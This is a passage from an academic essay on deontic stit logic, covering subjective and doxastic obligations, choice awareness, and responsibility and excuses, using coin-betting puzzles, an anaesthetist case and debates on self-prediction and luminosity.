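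It doesn't take total confusion to cause trouble. Suppose α recognises a bet on tails but can't tell betting heads from refraining, perhaps because two buttons look alike. Its information sets are {m1/h1, m1/h3, m2/h4, m2/h6} and {m1/h2, m2/h5}. In puzzle 2 the clusters then have these values:

| Option | Values in the cluster at m1 | Values in the cluster at m2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet heads | 10, 10 | 0, 10 |
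| Refrain | 10, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Bet tails | 0 | 10 |

Refraining pays at least as much as betting heads in both positions, and more in one, but the ordering can't reflect this because the two rows are identical. Refraining also no longer beats betting tails, because its cluster at m2 includes a 0, so all three options are optimal.

Whenever two options have the same clusters, L ⪯_s L′ and L′ ⪯_s L are the same condition. One option beats another only if the first condition holds and the second fails, so neither option can beat the other.

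These verdicts seem fair for the agent with the confusing buttons. It can't tell refraining apart from betting heads, so it can't knowingly refrain, and by the epistemic version of "ought implies can" it should have no subjective obligation to refrain. But an ordinary bettor knows which bet she is placing, and neither of the published conditions rules out this confusion. To get the intended solution, one has to add choice awareness as an axiom or build it into the model by hand, as Broersen and Ramírez Abarca do when they choose the three information sets.

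### Without the own action condition

In the earlier example, the agent bets while β is laying the coin and can see β's hand. It has choice awareness but violates the own action condition, because it also knows which way up β is laying the coin.

In puzzle 1 such an agent should bet on the side it sees. But a cluster is defined for a whole choice cell, and at the actual moment it always includes the whole cell. The cluster of betting heads is therefore still {h1, h4}, even when α can see that h4 won't happen. The ranking is the same as for an agent that sees nothing, so all three options are optimal and α has no subjective obligation to bet heads.

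So if α knows more than its own action guarantees, the subjective ought does not depend on the extra knowledge. Under the own action condition, α has no such extra knowledge. This is another reason to put the coin on the table before α bets in any model where α can see it.

### Without the same options everywhere

The own action condition and choice awareness now hold again, and α's options differ between the two moments. In this version of puzzle 1, the house can see the coin and accepts bets on tails only when the coin lies tails up. At m1 α can bet heads or refrain, and at m2 it can also bet tails. The information sets are {m1/h1, m2/h4} for heads, {m2/h5} for tails and {m1/h3, m2/h6} for refraining.

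| Option | Value in the cluster at m1 | Value in the cluster at m2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet heads | 10 | 0 |
| Bet tails | empty | 10 |
| Refrain | 5 | 5 |

The cluster of betting tails at m1 is empty. For one cluster to rank no higher than another, every history in the first must be worth at most as much as every history in the second, and an empty cluster satisfies this trivially in both directions. Comparisons with betting tails therefore depend only on m2, where betting tails is worth 10 and the alternatives are worth 0 and 5. So at m2 α subjectively ought to bet tails.

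α has no such obligation at m1, since it can't bet tails there. When α bets heads or refrains, it can't tell the two moments apart, so it doesn't know whether it has the obligation. The principle that α knows what it subjectively ought to do therefore fails, which defeats the purpose of having a subjective ought.

One way out is to redescribe the option as trying to bet tails, which α can do at both moments. If the house refuses the bet at m1 and α gets nothing, the option's values are 0 and 10. This is the original puzzle 1, in which all three options are optimal.

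Giving α the same options everywhere doesn't always prevent empty clusters. In the earlier example, α can lift the cup or leave it alone, and sees the coin only as it lifts. Lifting now pays €10 if the coin is heads up and nothing if it is tails up, while leaving the cup alone pays €5. Both options are open at both moments, but α can tell lifting at m1 from lifting at m2, so the cluster of lifting at the other moment is empty. α therefore subjectively ought to lift the cup at m1, where lifting pays €10 rather than €5, and leave it alone at m2, where lifting pays nothing. These verdicts match the objective ones even though α can't see the coin while deciding, because an option that reveals the facts is judged as if α had known them beforehand.

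With more moments, the ordering can even run in a circle. Imagine four moments at which the house offers different terms:

| Option | n0 | n1 | n2 | n3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet heads | 5 | 0 | not open | 10 |
| Bet tails | 5 | 10 | 0 | not open |
| Refrain | 5 | not open | 10 | 0 |

Suppose α knows which option it is taking but knows nothing about which of the four moments it is at, except that its option must be open there. At n0, where all three options are open, betting tails beats betting heads because of n1, refraining beats betting tails because of n2, and betting heads beats refraining because of n3. Every option loses to another, so none is optimal. By the truth condition for finitely many options, α subjectively ought to see to everything, including contradictions. The epistemic version of "ought implies can" also fails, because its proof began by picking an optimal option.

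Uniformity of historical possibility rules out all three examples, because the counterparts it requires ensure that no cluster is empty. Non-empty clusters make ⪯_s transitive, so the ranking has no cycles and an agent with finitely many options always has an optimal one.

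## Obligations relative to belief, and when ignorance excuses

The subjective ought compares options case by case, regardless of how likely each case is. In their 2021 logic, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen therefore add a third kind of obligation, the doxastic ought, which ranks options by expected utility.

### Expected deontic utility

The models give each agent α a function μ_α, where μ_α(A | B) is the probability that α assigns to A on the supposition that B. Write ‖φ‖ for the set of indices where φ is true and π_α(m/h) for α's information set at m/h. Then α believes φ after learning ψ, written B_α^ψ φ, if

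μ_α(‖φ‖ | ‖ψ‖ ∩ π_α(m/h)) = 1.

Plain belief is the special case where ψ is a tautology. The models take conditional probability as basic because an agent may learn something it had been certain was false. The condition then has probability 0, and the ratio that usually defines conditional probability is undefined.

The expected deontic utility of an option L at m is

EU_α(L) = Σ μ_α({m′/h′} | π_α(m′/h′)) · Value(h′),

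where the sum covers every moment m′ that α cannot rule out and every history h′ in the cluster of L at m′. Then ⊙_B[α]φ is true if, for every option with the highest expected utility, φ is true throughout that option's clusters. In other words, α doxastically ought to see to whatever all the maximising options bring about.

Let q be α's probability that the covered coin lies heads up, which is the same whichever option α takes. Betting heads is worth 10q and betting tails is worth 10(1 − q). In puzzle 1, where refraining pays 5, all three options tie at q = 0.5 and α has no obligation about the bet. At any other value of q, α ought to bet on the likelier side. In the mine case, leaving both shafts open is worth 9, so the rescuer ought to leave them open whenever q lies between 0.1 and 0.9. This verdict matches the usual intuition, and the subjective ought could not produce it.

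Beliefs affect only the ranking, so to be obligatory, φ must hold at every moment that α's knowledge doesn't rule out, including moments to which α gives probability 0. If α is certain in puzzle 1 that the coin is heads up, α ought to bet heads but has no doxastic obligation to win, because a bet on heads loses at m2. The doxastic ought therefore satisfies the same epistemic principle as the subjective one, ⊙_B[α]φ → ◇K_α φ, and α always knows its doxastic obligations.

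### The anaesthetist

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen take their main example from the 1982 film *The Verdict*. A patient needs urgent surgery. The anaesthetic will kill him unless his stomach has been empty for at least eight hours. He ate a full meal an hour before admission, but his chart has the wrong time. The doctor gives him the anaesthetic and he dies.

Let s be the moment of decision if his stomach is empty, and f the moment of decision if it is full.

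| Index | Patient | Doctor | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s/g1 | has not eaten | supplies the anaesthetic | 1 | 9/40 |
| s/g2 | has not eaten | refuses | 0 | 9/40 |
| f/g3 | has eaten | supplies the anaesthetic | −1 | 1/40 |
| f/g4 | has eaten | refuses | 0 | 1/40 |

The calculation excludes the remaining probability, which belongs to an earlier moment, when the patient eats or doesn't. f/g3 is what actually happens.

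The doctor knows whether she is supplying the anaesthetic but not whether the patient has eaten. Her information sets are therefore {s/g1, f/g3} and {s/g2, f/g4}. Within each, she gives probability 0.9 to the patient's not having eaten, so

EU(supply) = 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−1) = 0.8,
EU(refuse) = 0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.

| Kind of obligation | If he has not eaten | If he has eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | to supply | to refuse |
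| Subjective | neither | neither |
| Doxastic | to supply | to supply |

The doctor has no subjective obligation to supply or to refuse, because supplying is better in one case and refusing in the other. At f, she objectively ought to refuse but doxastically ought to supply. Of these two obligations, she knows only the doxastic one, and she acts on it.

The result depends on the value assigned to the patient's death. With these values, supplying has the higher expected utility whenever the doctor thinks it more likely than not that the patient hasn't eaten, even if she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that supplying will kill him. No anaesthetist would accept a one in ten risk of death to avoid a delay, so a much lower value for death is more realistic. If that value were −100, supplying would be worth 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, and she ought to refuse.

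The model also departs from the story, in which the doctor falsely believes the chart. In the model, she assigns probability 0.9 to the patient's not having eaten, which doesn't count as belief because belief requires probability 1. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen represent the chart by a conditional belief. If she learned that he hadn't eaten, she would believe that he hadn't and that she objectively ought to supply the anaesthetic. But a doctor who had read an accurate chart would have the same conditional belief, so it can't explain why the doctor in the story has an excuse. Assigning probability 1 would fit the story better. She would then believe, but not know, that the patient hadn't eaten, and supplying the anaesthetic would be right for her however bad his death would be. This version would need conditional probability as a basic notion, to say what she would believe if she found out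 about the meal.

### Weighing an option one is not taking

At f/g3, the doctor's information set contains only indices where she supplies the anaesthetic, so she assigns refusing probability 0. Using those probabilities to evaluate both options would give refusing a value of 0, even if its value were 5 in both cases. At f/g4, where she refuses, supplying would have a value of 0 for the same reason. The options would tie, and her obligation to supply would disappear as soon as she violated it.

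The formula avoids this problem by evaluating each option at the information set the agent would have if it took that option. It uses the probabilities given {s/g1, f/g3} for supplying and those given {s/g2, f/g4} for refusing. An option's expected utility therefore doesn't depend on what the agent goes on to do. One remark in the paper describes the probabilities as conditional on the agent's actual information set, but the formula and a footnote both use the option's information set.

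An agent may have been certain beforehand that it would not take some option. The definition of μ_α lets such an agent assign probability 1 to everything, given that it takes that option. Suppose α thinks heads and tails equally likely in puzzle 1 and is certain that it won't refrain. Refraining could then be worth 1 · 5 + 1 · 5 = 10, while each bet is worth 5, so α ought to refrain only because it was sure it wouldn't. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022), in *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*, exclude this by requiring every information set to have positive probability. Given choice awareness, α must then give some probability to each of its options. (Whether agents can have probabilities for their own acts at all is disputed.)

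A different difficulty arises when the option is evidence about the facts. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen vary the example to show that a subjective obligation doesn't imply a doxastic one:

| Index | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| s/g1, not eaten, supplies | 2 | 1/20 |
| s/g2, not eaten, refuses | 1 | 9/20 |
| f/g3, eaten, supplies | 0 | 9/20 |
| f/g4, eaten, refuses | 0 | 1/20 |

Supplying is better if the patient hasn't eaten and equally good if he has, so the doctor subjectively ought to supply. But supplying has an expected value of 0.1 · 2 + 0.9 · 0 = 0.2, and refusing has one of 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.9, so she doxastically ought to refuse.

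This happens because her probability that he has eaten is 0.9 if she supplies and 0.1 if she refuses, although her choice cannot affect whether he has eaten. The example has the structure of Newcomb's problem, and the formula gives the same answer as evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what it indicates. Causal decision theorists would use the same probability of a meal for both options and tell her to supply.

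Such conflicts can't occur if every moment α can't rule out has a positive probability that doesn't depend on the option taken, at least when no other agent is choosing at the same time. In that case, an option that subjectively beats another has higher expected utility. Every maximising option is therefore subjectively optimal, and α doxastically ought to see to whatever it subjectively ought to see to. The probabilities must be positive for this to hold. In puzzle 2, if α is certain that the coin is heads up, betting heads ties with refraining at 10, and α has no doxastic obligation to refrain.

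The example also assumes that the doctor knows what she is doing, which the models don't require. If all four indices formed a single information set, both options would have the same clusters and, with the original values, both would be worth 0.45 · 1 + 0.05 · (−1) = 0.4. The doctor would have no doxastic obligation to supply or to refuse, so she couldn't defend herself by saying she did what she ought to have done given her beliefs.

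### Modes of responsibility

Criminal lawyers distinguish between harm caused on purpose, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. These are modes of *mens rea*, the mental element of wrongdoing. Jan Broersen analysed such modes in a 2011 stit logic and derived three categories of responsibility from them: causal, informational and motivational. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) gives each category an active form, for bringing something about, and a passive form, for letting it happen.

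| Category | α brings about φ | α lets φ happen |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | [α]φ ∧ ◇[α]¬φ | φ ∧ ◇[α]¬φ |
| Informational | K_α[α]φ ∧ ◇K_α[α]¬φ | φ ∧ K_α¬[α]¬φ ∧ ◇K_α[α]¬φ |
| Motivational | the same, and I_α[α]φ | the same, and I_α¬[α]¬φ |

At f/g3, the doctor is causally responsible for the patient's death, since supplying the anaesthetic guarantees it and refusing would have prevented it. She isn't informationally responsible for it in either form, because for all she knows she is at s/g1, where the same option guarantees that he survives. But she is informationally responsible for supplying the anaesthetic, because she knows she is supplying it and could knowingly have refused.

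These formulas excuse too many people. A second doctor might think it 90 per cent likely that the patient has eaten and supply the anaesthetic anyway. She doesn't know that she is killing him either, so she too is only causally responsible for his death. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen suggest a variant of informational responsibility with belief in place of knowledge, but it doesn't apply to her either, because belief requires probability 1.

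The doxastic ought does distinguish the two doctors. For the second, supplying is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so she ought to have refused, and she knew that she was supplying. This suggests that not knowing about the meal should excuse a doctor only if she did what she doxastically ought to have done. This condition rules out the excuse for recklessness but not for negligence. A third doctor might be certain that the patient hasn't eaten because she never bothered to look at the chart. She doxastically ought to supply, just as she would if careful checking had made her certain, because the models take an agent's probabilities as given.

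To measure blame, Ramírez Abarca combines the categories with the obligations an agent violates. Blame is heaviest if the agent violates both an objective and a subjective obligation. It is lighter if it violates only a subjective one, and lighter still if it violates only an objective one. At each of these levels, it is low if the agent is only causally responsible, higher if it also acted knowingly, and highest if it acted intentionally too. (This logic also has an axiom saying that objective and subjective obligations never contradict each other, but whether its axioms are complete is an open problem.)

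By this measure, the first doctor deserves some blame for supplying the anaesthetic, because she objectively ought to have refused and knowingly didn't. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen include the doxastic ought too, under which she deserves praise for supplying it. They say that different combinations of obligations could raise or lower praise and blame, but give no rule for weighing the obligations against each other. She is excused only if the doxastic ought outweighs the objective one, and their definitions don't settle whether it does.

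The condition ◇K_α[α]¬φ, that α could knowingly have prevented φ, reflects the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. Ramírez Abarca admits that it leads to "leniency on blameworthy agents". Suppose a doctor must choose between a drug that always kills and one that kills only patients who have eaten. She doesn't know whether her patient has eaten, and gives him the drug that always kills. She knows that she is killing him, but she couldn't knowingly have saved him, so she isn't informationally responsible for his death.

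The 2022 definitions have no such condition and do count her as informationally responsible. But they also make agents responsible for every settled fact they know. The weaker condition ◇¬K_α[α]φ would avoid both results. It requires only that α could have done something other than knowingly see to φ.

### Pleading ignorance of one's own act

All of this assumes that the agents know which option they are taking. Suppose instead that α has the same information set on every history through m. Then α is never informationally responsible for anything at m, in either form:

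1. Suppose α is informationally responsible for φ at m/h. Then φ is true at m/h, and ◇K_α[α]¬φ is true there too.
2. So there is a history g through m such that α knows at m/g that it is seeing to ¬φ.
3. The information set at m/g is the same as at m/h, so it contains m/h.
4. So ¬φ is true at m/h, which contradicts step 1.

A nurse has a syringe labelled as poison, which she can inject or throw away. She knows that injecting it would kill the patient and that throwing it away would save him, and she injects it. If her two options share an information set, she doesn't know that she is injecting it, so she doesn't know that she is killing anyone. She can plead ignorance even though she is fully informed about the poison, and an agent who never knows what she is choosing could make the same plea for any act.

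Under choice awareness, the nurse cannot plead ignorance. She knows that she is injecting poison and that injecting it kills, so she knows that the patient will die. By positive introspection and the own action condition, she then knows that she is seeing to his death. If she had thrown the syringe away, she would have known that she was seeing to his survival. She is therefore informationally responsible.

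In Ramírez Abarca's models, an agent's intentions don't depend on choice awareness. An intention is a set of indices, and α intends φ if φ holds throughout one of α's intentions. Any two of α's intentions must overlap, so they are consistent. They are also the same at every index of every moment α can't rule out, so I_α φ → □K_α I_α φ holds, meaning that if α intends φ, it knows this whatever it does.

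A nurse without choice awareness can therefore know that she intends to kill the patient without knowing that she is doing so. Under the 2022 paper's definition of motivational responsibility, intention is enough, so she is motivationally responsible for the death. The 2023 definition also requires knowledge, so she is only causally responsible, which strengthens her plea.

Neither paper requires choice awareness, which allows for real excuses, such as mixing up two syringes. But omitting it also permits models in which every murderer has the excuse of not knowing which action they are choosing. It seems better to assume choice awareness by default and drop it only where something in the situation explains the agent's confusion.

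### Knowing how to comply

Ignorance can also cost an agent credit for doing the right thing. Areces, Cassano and colleagues (2023), in *A Deontic Logic of Knowingly Complying*, study this in a simpler logic without stit operators. Its models contain states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a set of lawful plans, where a plan is a finite sequence of actions. Each agent also has its own groups of plans that it cannot tell apart. The formula Kc_i(ψ, φ), read as "agent i knowingly complies with φ given ψ", is true if one of i's groups meets three conditions:

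1. Every plan in the group is lawful.
2. Every plan in the group can be carried through from any state where ψ holds.
3. Every plan in the group leads from those states only to states where φ holds.

In their example, a building is on fire. The emergency procedure tells people to pull the alarm, leave by the stairs or a ramp, and call the fire brigade. A third plan uses the lift, which is unlawful and may trap the person inside. Agent i has taken a safety course and puts the stairs and ramp plans in one group and the lift plan in another. Agent j puts all three in a single group. Both could reach safety lawfully, but only i knowingly complies, because j's single group also includes the lift plan.

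The example depends heavily on what "cannot tell apart" means. Agent j can tell a lift from a staircase but doesn't know that the difference matters. With choice awareness, j would know that it was taking the lift, and the model would have to represent its ignorance as uncertainty about whether lifts are allowed. The choice of model matters for excuses because courts accept ignorance of the facts much more readily than ignorance of the law.

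The operator's name is also slightly misleading. Kc_i(ψ, φ) requires only that a suitable group of plans exists, and it is true either at every state of a model or at none. If i panics and takes the lift, i still "knowingly complies" in this sense. The formula describes knowing how to comply, much as ◇K_α[α]φ describes what α could knowingly do, so it isn't enough to determine whom to blame. The logic is computationally manageable, however. Areces and colleagues show that deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete, while the same problem is undecidable for some fragments of stit logic.

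### Obligations from simulated actions

*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) takes another approach to uncertainty, using deontic action model logic. Each possible world has a number measuring its desirability. At a decision point, one agent has at least two available actions and simulates each one. Simulating an action keeps the worlds where its precondition holds, and the action's expected value is the average desirability of the kept worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. O_i(U, a | φ) means that agent i ought to perform a at decision point U under the condition φ. It is true if φ holds after a and no other action has a higher expected value.

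Simulating an action doesn't change how desirable any world is, so actions differ in value only because they keep different worlds. Each world must therefore already include an outcome. For the miners, we can take six worlds, one for each combination of a shaft they might be in and an action the rescuer might take. Blocking shaft A keeps one world where ten miners survive and one where none do, an average of 5 survivors. Blocking shaft B also averages 5, and leaving both open averages 9, so the rescuer ought to leave them open. The doxastic ought gives the same values at q = 0.5, since in both approaches an action's value depends on what the agent would know while doing it.

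The average treats all worlds as equally likely, and Cignarale leaves other probabilities to future work. Representing the anaesthetist's probability of 0.9 would take nine worlds without a meal for every world with one. With one world of each kind, supplying and refusing have the same average. Every action with the highest value is obligatory in this logic, so the doctor ought to supply and also ought to refuse. Under the doxastic ought, when options tie, she is obliged only to see to what they have in common.

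One of the axioms needs correcting. It states that

O_i(U, a | ¬φ) ↔ pre(a) ∧ ¬O_i(U, a | φ),

where pre(a) is the precondition of a. If a is possible but isn't the best action, like blocking shaft A, the left side is false and the right side is true. The last step of the soundness proof works only from left to right, and the completeness proof relies on the same equivalence. Adding to the right side that a has the highest expected value repairs the axiom.

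Cignarale usually assumes that acting agents can tell their available actions apart. Two simulated situations are then indistinguishable to the agent only if it performs the same action in both, which is choice awareness. He justifies the assumption by saying that the agent knows the results of its actions, but the assumption implies only that the agent knows which action it is performing. The rescuer who blocks shaft A knows that she is blocking it, but not whether she is saving anyone.

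Dropping the assumption would not change the ranking of actions, because the average for each action includes only worlds where the agent performs it. An agent that couldn't tell two buttons apart would still be obliged to press the better one, even though it couldn't do so knowingly.

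## Doubts about knowing one's own choice, and weaker axioms

Without choice awareness, the subjective ought loses most of its content, and almost anyone can plead ignorance of what they did. These are reasons to want the axiom to be true, but they don't show that it is. Some philosophers doubt that agents can have beliefs about a choice they are still making. Others doubt that people always know what they are doing.

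### Predicting a choice one is still making

Suppose α is still deciding in puzzle 2, where refraining pays €10 for certain and a bet pays €10 only if it is correct. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that α can't say how likely it is to refrain. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends two versions of this claim. On the weak version, an agent that is choosing must regard each of its options as a serious possibility, so it can't be certain which one it will take. On the strong version, it shouldn't assign any probabilities to its options.

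Both philosophers argue from bets. Suppose α thinks heads and tails are equally likely, so that refraining is worth 10 and each bet is worth 5. Someone offers α a side bet that pays €4 if α refrains. α can guarantee a win by refraining, which it prefers anyway, so it should pay any price below €4 for the side bet. If α's probability for an event is the share of the prize it would pay for a bet on that event, α is certain that it will refrain. By the weak thesis, refraining is then its only option, so it has nothing left to choose. Levi therefore rejects such probabilities for agents that are deliberating. He calls them useless for deliberation, but not incoherent.

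Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) reconstructs Spohn's argument that no single betting rate exists. If α is offered a side bet that it will bet heads, it should accept whenever the net gain is more than €5, because betting heads then beats refraining. Paying €1 for a prize of €7 and paying €100 for a prize of €106 both give a net gain of €6, so α should accept both bets. But the price is 14 per cent of the prize in the first bet and 94 per cent in the second, so neither percentage measures how likely α thinks it is to bet heads.

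The usual reply is that bets on one's own choices are a bad measure of belief. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so, so the bet changes the belief it was supposed to measure. James Joyce makes a similar complaint in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002). Hájek adds that a diner choosing her wine can still judge that she is more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol.

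He also objects that, on the strong thesis, an agent's probabilities vanish when it starts to deliberate and reappear when it stops, although it has learned nothing that would explain either change. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, find such gaps harmless. For example, a detective who was 75 per cent sure that the butler did it has no current estimate while she thinks over new evidence. They regard part of the dispute as verbal, since one could also say that she keeps her old estimate and marks it as out of date.

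The dispute matters for the doxastic ought. In Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's 2022 logic, an agent with choice awareness must give each of its options a positive probability, which it shouldn't do if Levi is right. Their 2021 logic is less open to this objection because it takes conditional probability as basic, and Levi and Rabinowicz agree that an agent can have probabilities for the consequences of an act without having one for the act itself.

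Rabinowicz adds a warning, which applies to the second version of the anaesthetist example. There the doctor's probability that the patient has eaten is 0.9 if she supplies the anaesthetic and 0.1 if she refuses. Her probability of supplying it is also 0.9 if he has eaten and 0.1 if he hasn't. Let s be her probability of supplying it and e her probability that he has eaten. Then

s = 0.9e + 0.1(1 − e) and e = 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s),

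and the only solution is s = e = 0.5. So she can't have all four conditional probabilities without also having a probability for her own choice. Levi denies that cases like Newcomb's problem, which depend on such probabilities, are proper decision problems.

None of this directly affects choice awareness, which concerns the time of acting. As Hájek notes, defenders of the strong thesis allow agents to have probabilities for their choices before they start deliberating and after they have decided. But stit logic has only one moment for choosing and acting. At m1/h1, α bets heads and is certain that it isn't betting tails, although betting tails is still open. This certainty violates the weak thesis if m1 is the time when α deliberates, but it is unproblematic if m1/h1 represents α making its choice.

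Hájek, criticizing Levi, explains why an agent can be certain that she will take one option while another is open. A diner who is certain that she will choose the red wine is still able to choose the white. In stit logic, ◇does(b) means that b is open, and ¬B_α ¬does(b) means that α doesn't rule out taking b. Levi treats the two as equivalent.

Choice awareness even implies a version of the weak thesis, for beliefs that α would have whichever option it took:

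1. Suppose that a and b are both open at m, and that α believes does(a) on every history through m.
2. On some history through m, α takes b. By choice awareness, it believes there that it is taking b.
3. Since taking b excludes taking a, axiom D rules out that α also believes does(a) on that history, which contradicts step 1.

The formula □B_α does(a) is false whenever α has an option other than a. The formula □B_α ¬does(a) is false whenever a is open to α, because α would believe does(a) if it took a.

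An axiom that forbids agents from being certain of their choice before they make it may rule out too much. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi 2026) describes people who are certain what they will decide but haven't decided yet. A friend who knows you well tells you that you will adopt the child, and you believe her, but you don't yet see the reasons as she expects you to. Hieronymi argues that deciding is pointless when the outcome won't depend on the decision, and that certainty alone doesn't make it pointless. If a genetic condition has a 30 per cent chance of becoming fatal whatever you do, the outcome is uncertain, yet you have nothing to decide. The adoption is certain only because it is certain what you will decide, so you still have a decision to make.

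A stit model can place α's prediction of its own choice at an earlier moment, as a belief about what α will do next. Choice awareness then applies only at the later moment, when α chooses. Under the own action condition, the prediction can't be knowledge, because nothing α does at the earlier moment guarantees what it will freely choose later.

Philosophers also disagree about where the belief at the time of acting comes from. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, compare two accounts. For Joyce, an agent's confidence that it will decide on an option rises and falls as the option looks better or worse, and the agent has decided once it is certain. On his view, such beliefs need no prior evidence because they are self-fulfilling. For Frank Ramsey, the agent first forms an intention, which normally gives it evidence of what it will do.

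The difference between Joyce's and Ramsey's accounts matters for choice awareness, although Liu and Price consider it mostly terminological. On Joyce's account, an agent can't decide without believing that it has decided, but on Ramsey's, the belief could come late or not at all, so choice awareness would be only a reliable regularity.

### Ten carbon copies

Elizabeth Anscombe held in *Intention* (1957) that we know what we are intentionally doing without observing it. Someone sawing a plank doesn't have to watch her arms to find out that she is sawing. Hieronymi draws a related distinction between two ways of expecting to lose a match. You may expect to lose because your opponent is better, or because you have decided to throw the match. In the second case you are relying on your reasons for losing, not on evidence that you will.

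If this is how people normally know what they are doing, choice awareness is very plausible. But Donald Davidson gave a counterexample to Anscombe's view in 1971. A man presses hard as he writes in order to make ten carbon copies, but he can't tell whether the pressure is reaching the last sheet. If it is, he is making ten copies intentionally without knowing it.

The defender of choice awareness can reply that the man knows his option and not its result. Suppose the paper is thin at moment k and thick at moment n, and he can't tell which moment he is at. Pressing hard produces ten copies at k but only six at n. At k, he sees to it that there are ten copies, and he knows that he is pressing hard, but he doesn't know that he is making ten copies. This has the same structure as a correct bet on the covered coin. Davidson's example therefore leaves choice awareness intact and refutes a stronger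 principle about intended results:

[α]φ ∧ I_α[α]φ → K_α[α]φ.

It also favours the 2022 definition of motivational responsibility over the 2023 one. The later definition requires knowledge, so under it the man isn't motivationally responsible for the ten copies he meant to make.

Anscombe could accept much of this reply. She pointed out that a man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that he is sawing Smith's plank. But the reply raises a problem when other people care about the result. Suppose an employer tells a clerk to make ten copies. Pressing hard is better than pressing lightly whatever the paper is like, so the clerk subjectively ought to press hard. But he has no subjective or doxastic obligation to make ten copies, because he can't do so knowingly. Only the objective ought can require him to make them.

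Another problem with this reply is that it can answer any counterexample. If the clerk's hand is numb, he may not know how hard he is pressing. We could then say that his option is merely to move the pen, and choose a still more modest description if he is unsure about that too. Protected in this way, the axiom can never be false, but it becomes a rule for naming options rather than a claim about agents. Duijf and colleagues come close to adopting such a rule, since on their account an action type is available to an agent only if the agent can knowingly perform it. Choice awareness is a claim about agents only when something else fixes the options, such as the rules of a game, the buttons on a machine or the wording of a law.

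### Margins for error

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson calls a condition luminous if anyone in it is in a position to know that they are in it. He argues that almost no interesting condition is luminous. His main example is a person who feels cold at dawn and warm at noon, but warms up too slowly to notice any change from one moment to the next.

Choice awareness implies that taking an option is luminous, so the argument applies to it. Suppose the clerk's possible pressures run from 1 to 10, and 6 or more counts as pressing hard. He can't distinguish adjacent pressures.

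1. At pressure 10 he is pressing hard, so by choice awareness he knows that he is.
2. Knowledge needs a margin for error. If he knows at some pressure that he is pressing hard, then the next pressure down, which feels almost the same to him, must also count as pressing hard.
3. So 9 counts as pressing hard, and by repeating the argument, so do 8, 7, 6 and 5.
4. But 5 doesn't count as pressing hard.

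So choice awareness must fail somewhere in the series. To see where, suppose that at each pressure the clerk considers only that pressure and the adjacent ones possible.

| Pressure | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He presses hard | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| He knows that he does | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| He knows that he knows | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

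Consider­ation of inexact knowledge gives one objection to positive introspection. A clerk can press at ten levels of pressure, of which 6 and above count as hard, but he can't tell adjacent levels apart. At 6 he presses hard without knowing it. At 7 he knows that he is pressing hard but doesn't know that he knows, so positive introspection fails too. Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada (2019), in *Introspection as an Action in Relational Models*, list this conflict between inexact knowledge and introspection among the main objections to the principle. S5 can't represent the clerk because it requires his indistinguishability relation to be transitive. The relation would then link all ten levels, and he would never know that he was pressing hard.

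One reply is that the argument works only when a series of small changes leads from one option to the other. Such a series links pressing hard to pressing lightly, but not betting heads to refraining when each has its own button. Even the clerk can knowingly press hard, by using a pressure of 7 or more, so ◇K_α does(*press-hard*) is true. The argument therefore doesn't rule out his having a subjective obligation to press hard.

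Selim Berker raised a more general objection in 2008. Step 2 assumes that the clerk's beliefs hardly change between neighbouring pressures, even where the facts do. This is reasonable for pressures but not for a condition that consists partly in having the belief, because the belief then changes exactly when the condition does. On Joyce's account, deciding is such a condition, so Williamson's argument is much stronger against knowledge of how hard one is pressing than against knowledge of what one has decided.

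The argument also doesn't refute the belief version of choice awareness, since a belief doesn't need a margin for error. The clerk could believe he is pressing hard when the pressure is from 6 to 10, and only then. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if his belief changed between 5 and 6, where he can't feel any difference.

### When a choice isn't carried out

Suppose α decides to bet heads, but its finger slips onto the button for refraining. If does(a) describes what actually happens, α refrains while believing that it is betting heads. Both versions of choice awareness are then false. A weaker axiom that requires α only to consider its actual option likely is also false, because α considers refraining unlikely.

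Much of decision theory excludes such cases by definition. For Levi, an act is an option only if the agent fully believes that it will perform the act if it chooses to. Joyce distinguishes the decision from the act but connects them with a principle he calls Efficacy. As Liu and Price explain it, the agent gives probability 1 to performing the act if it decides to perform it, and probability 1 to not performing the act if it decides against it.

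Game theorists sometimes allow for slips. In a trembling-hand equilibrium, as Hájek describes it, each player assigns a tiny probability to making an unintended move, and these probabilities are common knowledge. Such players can be certain which strategy they have chosen but not which move they will make.

In *Action, Failure and Free Will Choice in Stit Logic*, Broersen and Meyer (2014) distinguish freedom of choice, which is all the independence axiom guarantees, from freedom of will and freedom of action. They argue that a logic can separate choosing, acting and failing only if it includes the agent's own point of view, so they add knowledge operators.

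How failure affects agency depends on when the failure becomes settled. In 1890 William James described a patient who had lost all feeling in one arm. With his eyes closed and someone holding the arm down, the patient tried to raise it, and was astonished to find, on opening his eyes, that it hadn't moved. The obstacle was there before he tried. We can model this case with two moments he can't distinguish, one where the arm is free and one where it isn't. If the arm is free, trying to raise it guarantees that it goes up, so he sees to it that the arm goes up, though he doesn't know that he does.

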